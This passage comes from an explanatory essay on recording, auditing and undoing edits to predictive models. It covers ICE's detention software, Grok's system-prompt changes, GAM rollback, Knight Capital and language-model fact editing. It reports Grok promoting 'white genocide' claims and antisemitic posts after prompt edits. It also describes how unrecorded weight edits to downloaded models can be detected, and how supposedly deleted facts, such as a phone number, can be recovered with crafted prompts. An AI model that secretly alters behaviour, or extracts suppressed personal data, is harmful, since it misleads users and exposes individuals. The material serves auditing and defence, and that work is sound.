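| Supervisor to decide | 31 | 31 |
| Detain | 35 | 41 |

Judging by these counts, ICE changed the outcome of six of the 72 rules, but the effect on people was much larger. Hausman found that after the update the program referred cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often and recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. The number of rules leading to a supervisor hadn't changed, so the drop in referrals probably came from changes to the flight-risk scores in the same update. Running the old and new versions on the same past cases would have revealed the larger effect, which the rule counts didn't show.

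The day after the update, ICE managers told field offices by email that all recommendations would "now be compliant with" the executive orders. They encouraged staff to look at training materials as a refresher. The email didn't mention that the program would no longer recommend release.

Hausman measured the effect by comparing decisions made just before June 5 with those made just after, when little else should have changed. Nationwide, the share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Hausman couldn't separate the effect of the new flight-risk scores from that of removing the recommendation. The dataset also has no demographic information, so it can't show whether the change affected some nationalities more than others.

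The fall in New York was much steeper. In *Velesaca v. Decker*, Judge Hellerstein (2020) quotes Hausman's figures for people the program rated as a low risk both of fleeing and of endangering the public.

| Decision on low-risk people in New York | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Offered bond | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
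| Detained without bond | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

The software change can't explain all of this. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, found that New York officers began to depart from the program's recommendations in February 2017, four months before the change, which partly formalized what they were already doing. A record of edits alone would not have shown the start of this shift, which appears only in the log of decisions.

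The public learned of the change about a year later. In June 2018, after press reports, the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, confirmed in a statement to the news site Quartz that it had removed the recommendation (Defense One, 2018). If ICE had kept its logs for only six months, the minimum under the EU's AI Act, those from the time of the change would already have been deleted.

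Getting more detail took lawsuits. The New York Civil Liberties Union requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records, and sued when ICE refused, according to *The NYC ICE Office Has Pretty Much Stopped Releasing People* (McCormack and Belsher, 2020). Researchers had met similar resistance when they asked how the program assessed risk. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reports that the department first replied that it had "no records responsive" to their requests. They needed four years, a lawsuit and a settlement to obtain the scoring rules and the history of changes to them, and they received none of the evidence they had requested for the risk factors, their weights and the changes. Immigration judges, detainees and their lawyers could not see the program's recommendation in individual cases either.

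The agency therefore had an internal record with a date, a stated reason and a list of changes, but the record could not protect the people affected. The officials who made the change had the authority to make it and wanted its effect. Only people outside the agency had a reason to object, and they couldn't see the record.

The case also shows that requiring written reasons doesn't prevent one-sided overrides. Officers had to give a reason whenever they disagreed with the program. Before the update, they overrode well over half of its recommendations to release. They almost never overrode recommendations to detain, before or after the update. The duty to explain was the same in both directions, so it can't account for the difference. Hausman suggests that officers may have lacked the independence to go against what the agency wanted. Likewise, an editor may find it easier to write a reason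 for an edit that favors the result their manager wants than for one that does the opposite.

ICE denied having a policy of refusing release in New York. In March 2020, Hellerstein ordered the agency to return to individual assessments. A 2022 settlement requires officers to document each assessment and gives the detainees' lawyers regular reports, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. In March 2025, those lawyers told the court that the New York office had released one person between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). A judge later ordered ICE to comply with the settlement. The reports had not changed the office's behavior, but this time its opponents could see what it was doing and had a court order to enforce.

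### Grok's published instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made part of its edit record public. Its chatbot Grok follows a system prompt, a text that the company places before every conversation to steer the answers. Changing this text leaves the model's parameters alone, but, like a manual edit, it changes the system's behavior for all users without retraining.

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt that had bypassed its review process, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The company didn't reveal who had made the change or how, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. Without official details, people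 asked Grok, which produced a possible wording for the instruction, but this was poor evidence because chatbots often make things up.

xAI promised tighter checks and said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and its history, so that the public could review every change. The published history soon proved useful. The New York Times ran Grok with prompts from different dates and put 41 political questions to each version, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. With the prompt from May 16, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With a July prompt that told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, it took a position. This is the kind of reconstruction that a snapshot makes possible, although a saved prompt is only part of the system. If xAI had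 also changed the underlying model, the old prompt would not fully bring back the old behavior.

The history also let outsiders follow individual repairs. When Grok 4 gave bad answers about its identity, including that its surname was "Hitler", xAI explained the problem and changed the prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) could match each explanation to the lines xAI added. In one line, xAI told Grok not to search the web or X when asked about its identity or preferences. Willison could also see that xAI later added the words "even when asked".

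But the published record was incomplete. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a published instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Days later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI, however, attributed the posts to a code update on the night of July 7 that had brought back some old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of these described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and Willison found that this sentence did not appear anywhere in the published history.

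Outsiders therefore knew of two changes that might have caused the failure but could examine only one before xAI's explanation. They couldn't tell how much each had contributed. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing them automatically whenever the company deployed a new one. Even that might have missed the July 7 change if another part of the program added the old instructions after reading the prompt file. A complete record would store the full text that reaches the model. The equivalent for a GAM is to fingerprint the model that is producing scores, not the file in the editing tool.

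The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) reported that xAI regularly released its system prompts, while Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems.

### Reasons that nobody checks

The edit record of a hospital or bank will usually stay private, so its value depends on who reads it inside the organization. Suppose an auditor reads a random 20 of 200 entries, five of which hide a dishonest edit. The auditor has about a 41% chance of reading at least one of the five. Reading 60 entries would raise the chance to 84%. Random selection matters because an editor who knows that the auditor always reads the largest edits can split a large one into several small ones.

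An auditor can read a dishonest entry without recognizing it as dishonest. They are more likely to catch it if they look at the difference and the affected cases and guess the purpose of the edit before reading the stated reason. A few times a year, someone who didn't work on the model could try to rebuild the current version from the record and compare the fingerprints of the two. If they don't match, either an entry is wrong or somebody has changed the model without recording it.

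Honest editors also invent reasons. The team that reviewed the intensive care model in Münster tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence, and probably believed them. A signature or a larger message box would not have helped. A reason is easier to check when it comes with a test and a date, like the 72-hour recount in the sepsis entry. An auditor with no medical training can look for the result on June 1. If nobody has done the recount, the hospital is still raising these children's scores based on a guess.

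## Undoing edits and rolling back a released model

If the 72-hour recount shows that the dip in the sepsis model had some other cause, the hospital may want to reverse its edit. How hard this is depends on what has happened since. An editor who has just made the change can click undo. If other edits have followed, someone has to remove that one and keep the rest. If the hospital already uses the edited model, it needs a rollback, which means putting an earlier version back into service.

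GAM Changer users can also return to any saved version, but returning to version 3 of 10 removes the seven later edits from the model. Wang and colleagues don't describe a way to remove only one earlier edit. They planned to let users merge separate series of edits into one model, which raises the same difficulty when two people have edited the same part of a curve.

### Removing one edit and keeping the later ones

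Edits to different features are easy to undo separately because a GAM adds up its terms. Suppose an editor raises the score of one temperature bin by 0.12 and later lowers the score of one breathing-rate bin by 0.20. A child in both bins now has a total score 0.08 lower than before the edits. Undoing the temperature edit by subtracting 0.12 from that bin leaves the child's score 0.20 lower than the original, as if the editor had made only the breathing-rate edit.

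This works only if the constant $\beta_0$ is right too. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains that adding an amount to a shape function and subtracting it from the constant leaves every prediction unchanged, and that centering a curve does this. Suppose an edit raises the scores of 10% of patients by 0.5 and the tool then centers the curve again, lowering the whole curve by 0.05 and raising the constant by 0.05. If someone later restores the old curve but keeps the new constant, every patient's score is 0.05 too high, which raises their odds by about 5%.

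Subtracting an edit also fails to undo it if a program refitted the model to accommodate the request, as in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*. Refitting shifts the other curves slightly, and restoring only the edited curve would leave those shifts in place.

Undoing one edit can remove the reason for another, even when the two are arithmetically independent. For example, an editor may have lowered the breathing-rate curve because the temperature edit was causing too many alarms. If someone then undoes the temperature edit, the breathing-rate edit is no longer needed and may cause missed cases.

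Edits to the same bins are harder to separate. Suppose three bins with equal numbers of patients have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. An editor adds 0.3 to the last bin, which gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. A colleague then applies the monotone tool to all three bins, but it changes nothing because the scores already rise. Later, a reviewer rejects the addition to the last bin.

Subtracting 0.3 gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the curve falls again, although the colleague wanted it to rise. The alternative is to replay the monotone edit on the original scores, without the addition. The tool then replaces 0.5 and 0.3 with their average, which gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

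The table shows what happens with other later edits to the same three bins.

| Later edit | Scores with both edits | Addition removed by subtraction | Later edit replayed without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise all bins by 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Make monotone (increasing) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Interpolate | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 |
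| Align to the right | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Delete | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −0.3 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two methods agree only when the later edit adds a fixed amount. The other tools calculate new scores from the old ones or overwrite them, so subtraction can leave a curve that nobody intended. After a deletion, subtraction creates a negative contribution where there was none.

Replaying follows the later editor's instruction, but it can produce a curve that nobody has seen. In the monotone example, the middle bin drops from 0.5 to 0.4, which lowers the odds for its patients by about 10%, although the reviewer had objected only to the last bin. The replayed curve therefore needs the same approval as a new edit.

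To allow replay, the edit record has to store each instruction with its range and settings. Snapshots alone aren't enough, because those taken before and after the monotone edit are identical. For the same reason, a program that checks for conflicts should compare the ranges the editors selected, since comparing changed bins would find no conflicts here.

### Whether easy undo makes editors careless

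Wang and colleagues argue that reversible actions promote accountable editing because users can easily fix their mistakes. But people may also take less care over a change they can reverse with one click. The 2022 study can't settle this because all seven data scientists had undo. The loan-fairness experiments by Taka and colleagues don't either, because the participants who had undo also had live figures.

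Undo makes edits easy to try, so people will probably try more of them, and more will look good by chance. It would be better to have the tool count the edits that people reverse than to remove undo. Without undo, an editor who drags the wrong bin would have to repair it by hand, and a cautious physician might not dare to fix a dangerous curve at all.

To measure the effect of undo directly, researchers could plant errors in a model's curves and give an undo button to a randomly chosen half of the editors. They could then compare how many errors each group fixes, how many correct parts of the curves each group damages, and how well the finished models perform on a held-out test set.

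### Releasing an edited model in stages

Undo in the editing tool has no effect on a model that is already producing scores elsewhere. A hospital or lender can prepare for a rollback with a release in four steps:

1. Run the edited model silently beside the old one. Both score every new case, but staff see only the old scores.
2. Release the edited model for a few cases, for instance on one ward or at one branch.
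3. Before that release, write down which figures will trigger a rollback and who will carry it out.
4. Keep the old version runnable, together with the pipeline that prepares its data.

Silent running catches problems that stored data can hide. *COMPOSER-LLM* describes running a sepsis model in "silent mode" on live clinical notes, some of which were incomplete at the time of scoring. Notes in a research dataset may be complete because someone finished them later. Silent running also exposes no patient to the edit, so the hospital can use it on every ward at once.

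A silent period is slow for rare cases. The pneumonia edit for patients over 100 affected 0.56% of the loaded cases. At that rate, a hospital with 50 pneumonia patients a week would see one such patient about every three and a half weeks. The hospital can count changed decisions faster on past records, and use the silent period mainly to look for faults in the live data.

A small release then shows how people respond to the scores. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes a hospital network that introduced new models first at its main hospital, where four senior physicians from five medical units tested the tool. Each week physicians reviewed patients, commented in writing on every prediction and met with the technical team. This process is a lot of work for one small edit, but reading every changed prediction would be manageable because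 a local edit changes few of them.

The best triggers are figures that the hospital can calculate before it knows which children had sepsis, such as the number of alarms that only the edited model raises. Suppose the editor predicted at most 8 extra alarms per 5,000 children, or 1.6 per 1,000. The hospital could agree to withdraw the edit if it causes six or more extra alarms among the first 1,000 children. If the prediction is right, chance alone would trigger a rollback less than 1% of the time. If the edit really causes 8 extra alarms per 1,000, five times the predicted maximum, this rule has about an 81% chance of catching it.

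### How late outcomes delay detection

Some harm shows up only in outcomes. Suppose an edit affects five patients a week and doubles their risk of a bad outcome from 10% to 20%. A single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 70 of these patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If $n$ is the number of patients needed, $r$ the number affected each week and $d$ the number of weeks before an outcome is known, then

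$$\text{weeks until detection} = \frac{n}{r} + d$$

More people receive edited scores while the hospital waits for the last outcomes, so the number affected by then is $n + rd$.

| Delay before the outcome is known | Time until detection | People affected by then | Extra bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 14 weeks | 71 | 7 |
| 30 days | 18 weeks | 91 | 9 |
| 1 year | 66 weeks | 330 | 33 |

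A two-day delay is realistic for some sepsis models, such as those in *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, which estimate whether a child will develop sepsis within 48 hours. But a lender may have to wait a year or more to see who repays. A doubling of risk is also an unusually large effect. If the edit raised the risk from 10% to 12%, detecting the increase would take about 1,470 patients, or more than five and a half years at five patients a week.

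With a 30-day delay, releasing the model to a fifth of the patients only reduces the number affected before detection from 91 to 74. The test still needs 70 affected patients, and they now arrive at one a week, so detection takes 74 weeks instead of 18. With a one-year delay, the number affected falls from 330 to about 120. A small release therefore protects people best against failures that are obvious from a few cases. For subtler harm, the hospital has to rely on the reasons for the edit and on reviewing individual records.

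Outcomes can also mislead when they arrive, because doctors may use a timely prediction to prevent the condition it predicts, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out. A rollback rule that counts every alarm without a later illness as a failure could undo an edit that helped doctors prevent illness.

Wang and colleagues planned to adapt their edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance there over time. No results seem to have been published, so there is still no evidence on whether those edits helped any children.

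Research on other sepsis models suggests what such a follow-up would involve. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compares deaths, long stays and antibiotic use in 86,884 hospital encounters from before clinicians could see the model's scores and 14,254 from afterwards. The researchers also estimated what would have happened without the model, partly because the later period ran only from late August to December 2024, so a simple comparison could have confused the model's effect with the season's. If an edit affected 1% of patients, only about 140 of the later encounters could be used to measure its effect.

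### When a reversal makes things worse

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a system change at the trading firm Knight Capital that caused visible damage within minutes. An attempt to reverse the change increased the damage. The system sent orders to stock exchanges and wasn't a predictive model, but its failure shows what can go wrong when people restore only part of an earlier version. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

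Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused Power Peg's on-off signal, so an order carrying that signal would start the new function on an updated server but Power Peg on a server that hadn't been updated.

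The firm installed the code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. That server received 212 customer orders on August 1. Power Peg kept sending orders to the market because it received no notice that the customers' orders were complete. While staff searched for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the signal, so they started Power Peg on those servers too.

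In about 45 minutes, Knight bought and sold more than 397 million shares. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of the failure.

Staff had restored the old code, but the orders reaching it were new. A hospital could make the same mistake if it released an edited sepsis model together with a change from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If it then rolled back only the model, the old curve would score a child's temperature of 39.7°C (about 103.5°F) as if it were 39.7°F. The program might not report an error, because the original temperature curve has a score for 39.7. It ran from 10 to 120°F because the training data contained faulty readings.

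The old version can also stop working while nobody uses it, as Power Peg did after 2005. To find such a problem before an emergency, the hospital can run a fixed set of past cases through the old version's whole pipeline every month and compare the scores with stored ones. A difference would show that something has changed in the software or the data.

Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop trading. Staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A rollback plan should therefore name someone who may switch the model off without first finding the cause of the fault. For many hospitals, hiding the scores for a day and relying on clinicians' judgment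 would be safer than hurriedly returning to an old version.

### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback changes only future scores. Patients a hospital sent home have already left, and applicants a lender refused may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, so the organization has to find these people separately. If a lender handles 500 applications a week and an edit changes 3% of its decisions for 12 weeks, it has 180 cases to reopen. If the lender kept the old model running in the background after the release, it already has a list of these cases. Otherwise, it needs the stored inputs for all 6,000 applications to work out what the old model would have decided.

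The data may not return to normal either. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change what they predict. In its example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because the model predicts a high risk of default, and the expensive loan makes default more likely. The paper assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever the bank uses it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a setting without memory, in which people respond to each model as if it were the first. Under that assumption, a rollback would immediately restore the old data, but borrowers who took expensive loans under the edited model still have to repay them.

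Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the data depend on earlier models too. They give the example of loan applicants who adapt to a bank's rules at different speeds, so some are still responding to an older model. In one version of their framework,

$$d_t = (1-\delta)\,d_{t-1} + \delta\,D(\theta_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the mix of data in month $t$, $D(\theta_t)$ is the data that the current model would eventually produce on its own, and $\delta$ is the share of the mix that adjusts each month.

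Suppose $\delta$ is 0.3 and a lender uses an edited model for six months before rolling it back. By then, $1 - 0.7^6$, or 88%, of the mix reflects the edited model. That share is still 30% three months after the rollback and 10% after six, and it falls below 5% only in the ninth month. Anyone who judges the restored model by its first few months would therefore partly be measuring the effects of the edit. These figures rely on the simplifying assumption that the edited model's share declines steadily. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on past models in any way, and in that case the lender has no simple formula for how long to wait.

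Stored records don't fade. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated retraining a model on records that its own mistakes had affected. They used data on 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10% of whom died. In their scenario, the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch from treatment to comfort care, and the patient does die. The record then makes the prediction look correct, and developers train the next version on it.

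In one simulation, the model at first wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. This rate rose with each update, even though the researchers reset the threshold every time to hold it at 20% on the available data. The AUC stayed stable. In another simulation, a model not updated since 1997 outperformed one that developers kept retraining on affected records, but retraining was better when the records were unaffected.

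Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. In the basic scenario, doctors always follow the model and every false prediction of death comes true. The false positive rate generally rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model less often. But the same mechanism could bring back some of an edit's errors after a rollback, if a hospital restores the old model and then retrains it on records from the months when the edited one was in use.

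The hospital should therefore note in each record which version of the model scored the patient. Adam and colleagues tested several ways of leaving out suspect records before retraining. Dropping every case that the model had flagged worked best, and came close to removing only the incorrect labels. It also improved the AUC without feedback, so part of the benefit may be specific to their data. After an edit to a GAM, the hospital has fewer records to set aside, because only patients in the edited bins received different scores. But leaving out those records removes data from the part of the curve that someone thought needed correcting.

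Staff habits can outlast an edit as well. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how people cope when a system they know changes. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing if they got the right answer from the computer instead. Accepting all the advice earned nothing on average, so to make money workers had to learn where the AI failed, for instance on blue squares.

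Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers received an updated AI that was right 85% of the time. They earned more if it made no new kinds of mistakes. If it failed on objects the old version had handled correctly, they earned less than people whose AI had not improved, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The task was an artificial game, and nobody in it returned to an earlier version. But a rollback is also an update for staff who are used to an edited model, so it could cause the same problem.

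Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score, the share of the previous version's correct predictions that the next version also gets right. Suppose that among 100 patients in an edited range, the old model predicted correctly for 60, the edited model for 80, and both for 50. A rollback then keeps only 50 of the 80 correct predictions that staff have come to expect, a score of 0.63. If the old model was correct for 4,250 of all 5,000 patients and the two versions agree outside the edited range, the rollback's overall score is 0.99. A doctor treating one of those 100 patients needs to know which temperatures or ages the change affects, so an announcement saying only that "the previous model is back" would be of little use.

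## Editing neural networks, where the full effect cannot be seen

After editing a GAM, a hospital can tell its doctors exactly which ages or temperatures the change affects, because every curve is visible in full. A developer who edits a neural network can't list the affected inputs in this way. The network multiplies its input by a series of large tables of numbers called weights, and most weights contribute to most answers. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights. Changing some of them to correct one answer may alter others, and the developer can find out only by testing the model on more questions.

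People edit language models even though they cannot see the full effect, because retraining is expensive. They may want to update the name of a head of government or remove someone's phone number. The person chooses the new answer and a program works out the weights, so the edit is less manual than dragging a bin.

### How MEMIT changes one answer

MEMIT, a widely studied editing method from 2023, can change thousands of facts at once, but it is easiest to follow with one fact. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the musician Spike Hughes as an example. The model completes "Spike Hughes originates from" with "London", and the edit should make it answer "Philadelphia". The new answer is deliberately false, so the model can't have learned it in training.

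A language model splits text into words or parts of words, called tokens, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network adds something to these vectors. Part of the layer works roughly like a lookup table: it computes a key from the token's vector, multiplies the key by a table of weights, and adds the resulting value to the vector. MEMIT changes the weights so that the key for Spike Hughes produces a different value:

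1. The developer picks a run of neighboring layers that earlier experiments have linked to recalling facts.
2. The program takes the vector for "Hughes", the last token of the name, at the highest of these layers. It adjusts this vector in small steps until the model completes the sentence with "Philadelphia". It does this with various random texts in front of the sentence, so that the result doesn't depend on one context.
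3. Starting at the lowest layer, the program assigns each layer a share of the change. With five layers, the first covers a fifth of the gap between the current vector and the target, the second a quarter of what remains, and so on.
4. At each layer, it calculates new weights that bring the value for Spike Hughes close to its target while disturbing other values as little as possible. It estimates the other keys from a sample of ordinary text.
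5. It recalculates the vectors with the new weights before moving up to the next layer.

The fourth step is a compromise, and its formula shows where an edit can spill over. If $k$ is the key for Spike Hughes and $r$ is the change in value that the layer should make, the edit changes the value for any other key $q$ by

$$r \times \left(k^{\top}(C + kk^{\top})^{-1}q\right)$$

where $C$ summarizes the keys in ordinary text. The expression in parentheses is a single number that measures how much $q$ overlaps with $k$. If the two keys are the same, the edit changes both values equally.

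This happens easily, because the model processes text from left to right and the vector for "Hughes" can't depend on the words that follow. "Spike Hughes originates from" and "Spike Hughes worked as" therefore produce the same key. Words before the name can affect the vector, but Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that a subject's vectors were very similar across differently worded prompts. The edit changes what the model retrieves about Spike Hughes whatever the question, so later layers have to keep "Philadelphia" out of answers where it doesn't belong.

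### What the usual checks miss

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists three checks that researchers have traditionally used to judge an edit: whether it works on the edited prompt (reliability), whether it carries over to rephrasings (generalization), and whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same (locality). A developer could run all three after every edit, much as GAM Changer recomputes accuracy.

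In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported what happens when someone also asks an edited model a different question about the same subject. They edited three models with seven to nine billion weights each, inserting false facts one at a time from EVOKE, a collection of 1,489, and testing the model after each edit. The table shows how often the model gave the inserted answer a higher probability than the original or correct one, before and after editing with MEMIT. This rate should be high in the first two rows and low in the last two.

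| Question | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited one | Spike Hughes originates from | 6%, then 100% | 13%, then 99% | 11%, then 100% |
| The same, rephrased | Spike Hughes is native to | 8%, then 99% | 16%, then 96% | 13%, then 99% |
| The same, about someone else | Max Mosley originates from | 10%, then 18% | 16%, then 21% | 14%, then 19% |
| A different one about the same subject | The profession of Spike Hughes is | 2%, then 73% | 2%, then 70% | 6%, then 75% |

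A developer who saw only the first three rows, the usual checks, would probably approve the edit. But in the fourth row, the edited Qwen model ranked the inserted answer above the correct one for 345 of 458 questions, as if "Philadelphia" were a more likely profession than "musician".

Ye and colleagues explain this as overfitting to the subject. The edit is meant to teach the model that Spike Hughes comes from Philadelphia, but the cruder rule "answer Philadelphia whenever Spike Hughes comes up" fits the single sentence used for the edit equally well.

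Other methods fail in different ways. MEND, which uses a second network to calculate the new weights, overfitted to the subject in only 26% of cases on Llama. But when the same question was about someone else, the edited model favored the inserted answer in 60% of cases, compared with 18% for MEMIT. A developer's choice between the two would depend on which check they ran.

Part of MEMIT's problem comes from a setting in the second step of the procedure. The program usually adjusts the vector in large increments, which push it far outside the normal range. Many later methods copied this setting because it was fast and edits still succeeded, so testing only the edited question could not have revealed the fault. When Ye and colleagues used much smaller increments on Llama, the model overfitted less than with MEMIT-LTI, a version some of the same researchers had earlier designed to reduce overfitting.

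The 70–75% figure compares the probabilities of only two answers, and a third may be more probable than both. The test also used unfinished sentences instead of a conversation, so a chatbot wouldn't necessarily give Philadelphia as the musician's profession three times out of four. Ye and colleagues separately asked the models two-step questions as a chatbot user would, such as which famous food people associate with the city Spike Hughes comes from. Another language model graded how well the answers used the new fact. The MEMIT-edited models scored between 52 and 61 out of 100, compared with 3 to 6 before editing. Edits may therefore work better in ordinary use than the older tests suggest. But the chat test covered only these two-step questions, so it doesn't show how often the models would get the musician's profession wrong in conversation.

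Testing an edit with more questions helps only if they cover the answers it might change. If a developer asks 300 randomly chosen questions and the edit changes none of the answers, the true share of changed answers is probably below 1%. That estimate applies only to questions drawn from the same source, and a random sample will almost never include one about Spike Hughes. A better test would combine a list of questions about the edited subject with a large sample of real questions from past users. The developer could run the original and edited models on all of them and read the answers that differ.

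### Thousands of edits in a row

A person can edit 1,000 bins of a GAM without changing the others. In a language model, successive edits change the same tables of weights, so each edit can disturb earlier ones. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 successive edits to each of four models. As edits accumulate, a model can lose earlier edits, facts that nobody meant to change, and eventually its general language ability.

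| How the method treats earlier edits | How long it typically holds up | Largest possible growth of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them, like standard MEMIT | A few hundred edits | In proportion to the number of edits |
| Tries to protect them, like AlphaEdit | Thousands of edits | In proportion to the logarithm of that number |
| Gives the result of making all edits at once | At least 10,000 edits | Stays below a fixed limit |

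On Llama 3, standard MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed by about 2,000 edits. A version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits lasted longer, but at around 6,000 edits the model's weights grew sharply and its performance collapsed.

The last column of the table helps explain the order. Suppose each edit can add at most an amount $c$ to the size of the weights. After 10,000 edits, the total could reach $10{,}000c$. If a method protects earlier edits, each new one has less room to change the weights, and the limit for edit number $t$ falls to about $c/t$. The total is then at most

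$$c\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10000}\right) \approx 9.8c$$

The third method calculates every edit from the original model instead of the latest version, which keeps the total below a fixed limit. This resembles the approval policies that limit gradual decline by comparing each new version with the original. The developer must keep the original weights. The result exactly matches making all edits at once only if the layers don't affect one another's edits. MEMIT doesn't meet this condition, but the method still performed well with it.

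With this version of MEMIT on Qwen3 8B, 98.8% of edits worked after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. But the edited model kept its original answer to only 11.3% of unrelated prompts after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. On a second dataset, the share stayed at about 38%. A stable exam score is therefore poor evidence that the edits left unrelated facts unchanged.

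### Finding and undoing an edit that nobody recorded

An organization that downloads a language model may want to know whether someone has tampered with it. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to find this out from the edited weights alone, without the original model or any record of the edit.

Their method for undoing edits uses a standard calculation to split a table of weights into simple patterns that add up to the original, ranked from strongest to weakest. ROME, the predecessor of MEMIT, adds a single pattern to one table, often strong enough to rank near the top, so the researchers removed the strongest patterns and kept the rest.

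The same idea can help detect an edit. The test is to remove different numbers of patterns and count how many different continuations the model gives for a passage of ordinary text. GPT-J, an older model, gave an average of 2.46 different continuations with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. For Llama 3 the gap was smaller, 1.84 against 1.36, so an edit would be harder to spot.

To identify the inserted answer, the researchers trained part of the model on hundreds of examples of edited weights. The table shows how often they identified it after a single edit, and how often removing patterns restored the first token of the original answer.

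| Editing method and model | Inserted answer identified | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 99% | 95% |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 96% | 80% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 63% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 55% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 3% | 64% |

The best results come from the oldest model and the simplest editing method. AlphaEdit leaves a much fainter trace, and undoing its edits on Llama 3 required removing 2,162 patterns instead of 15 or fewer. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because they are the best results among all the numbers of patterns tried, and someone without the original model couldn't tell which number was best.

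Removing an edit doesn't always bring back the old answer. In one example, an edit changed a model's answer about a singer's citizenship from Canada to Belgium. After the edit was removed, the model answered "the United States".

Later studies suggest that the old fact usually survives an edit. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that switches off 4.5% to 15% of the weights in an edited layer. The mask made the original answer more probable than the inserted one for 68% to 82% of the edits it had not been trained on, depending on the model and method. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact without erasing it.

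Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old answers from edited models without changing any weights. Placing a short sequence of trained vectors in front of a question restored the original model's top answer for 80% of new edited facts. A version made of ordinary text, which a user could type, worked for 49%. Training the sequences required examples of edits with known original answers. A model edited to delete personal information may therefore still contain a phone number that it no longer gives when asked directly.

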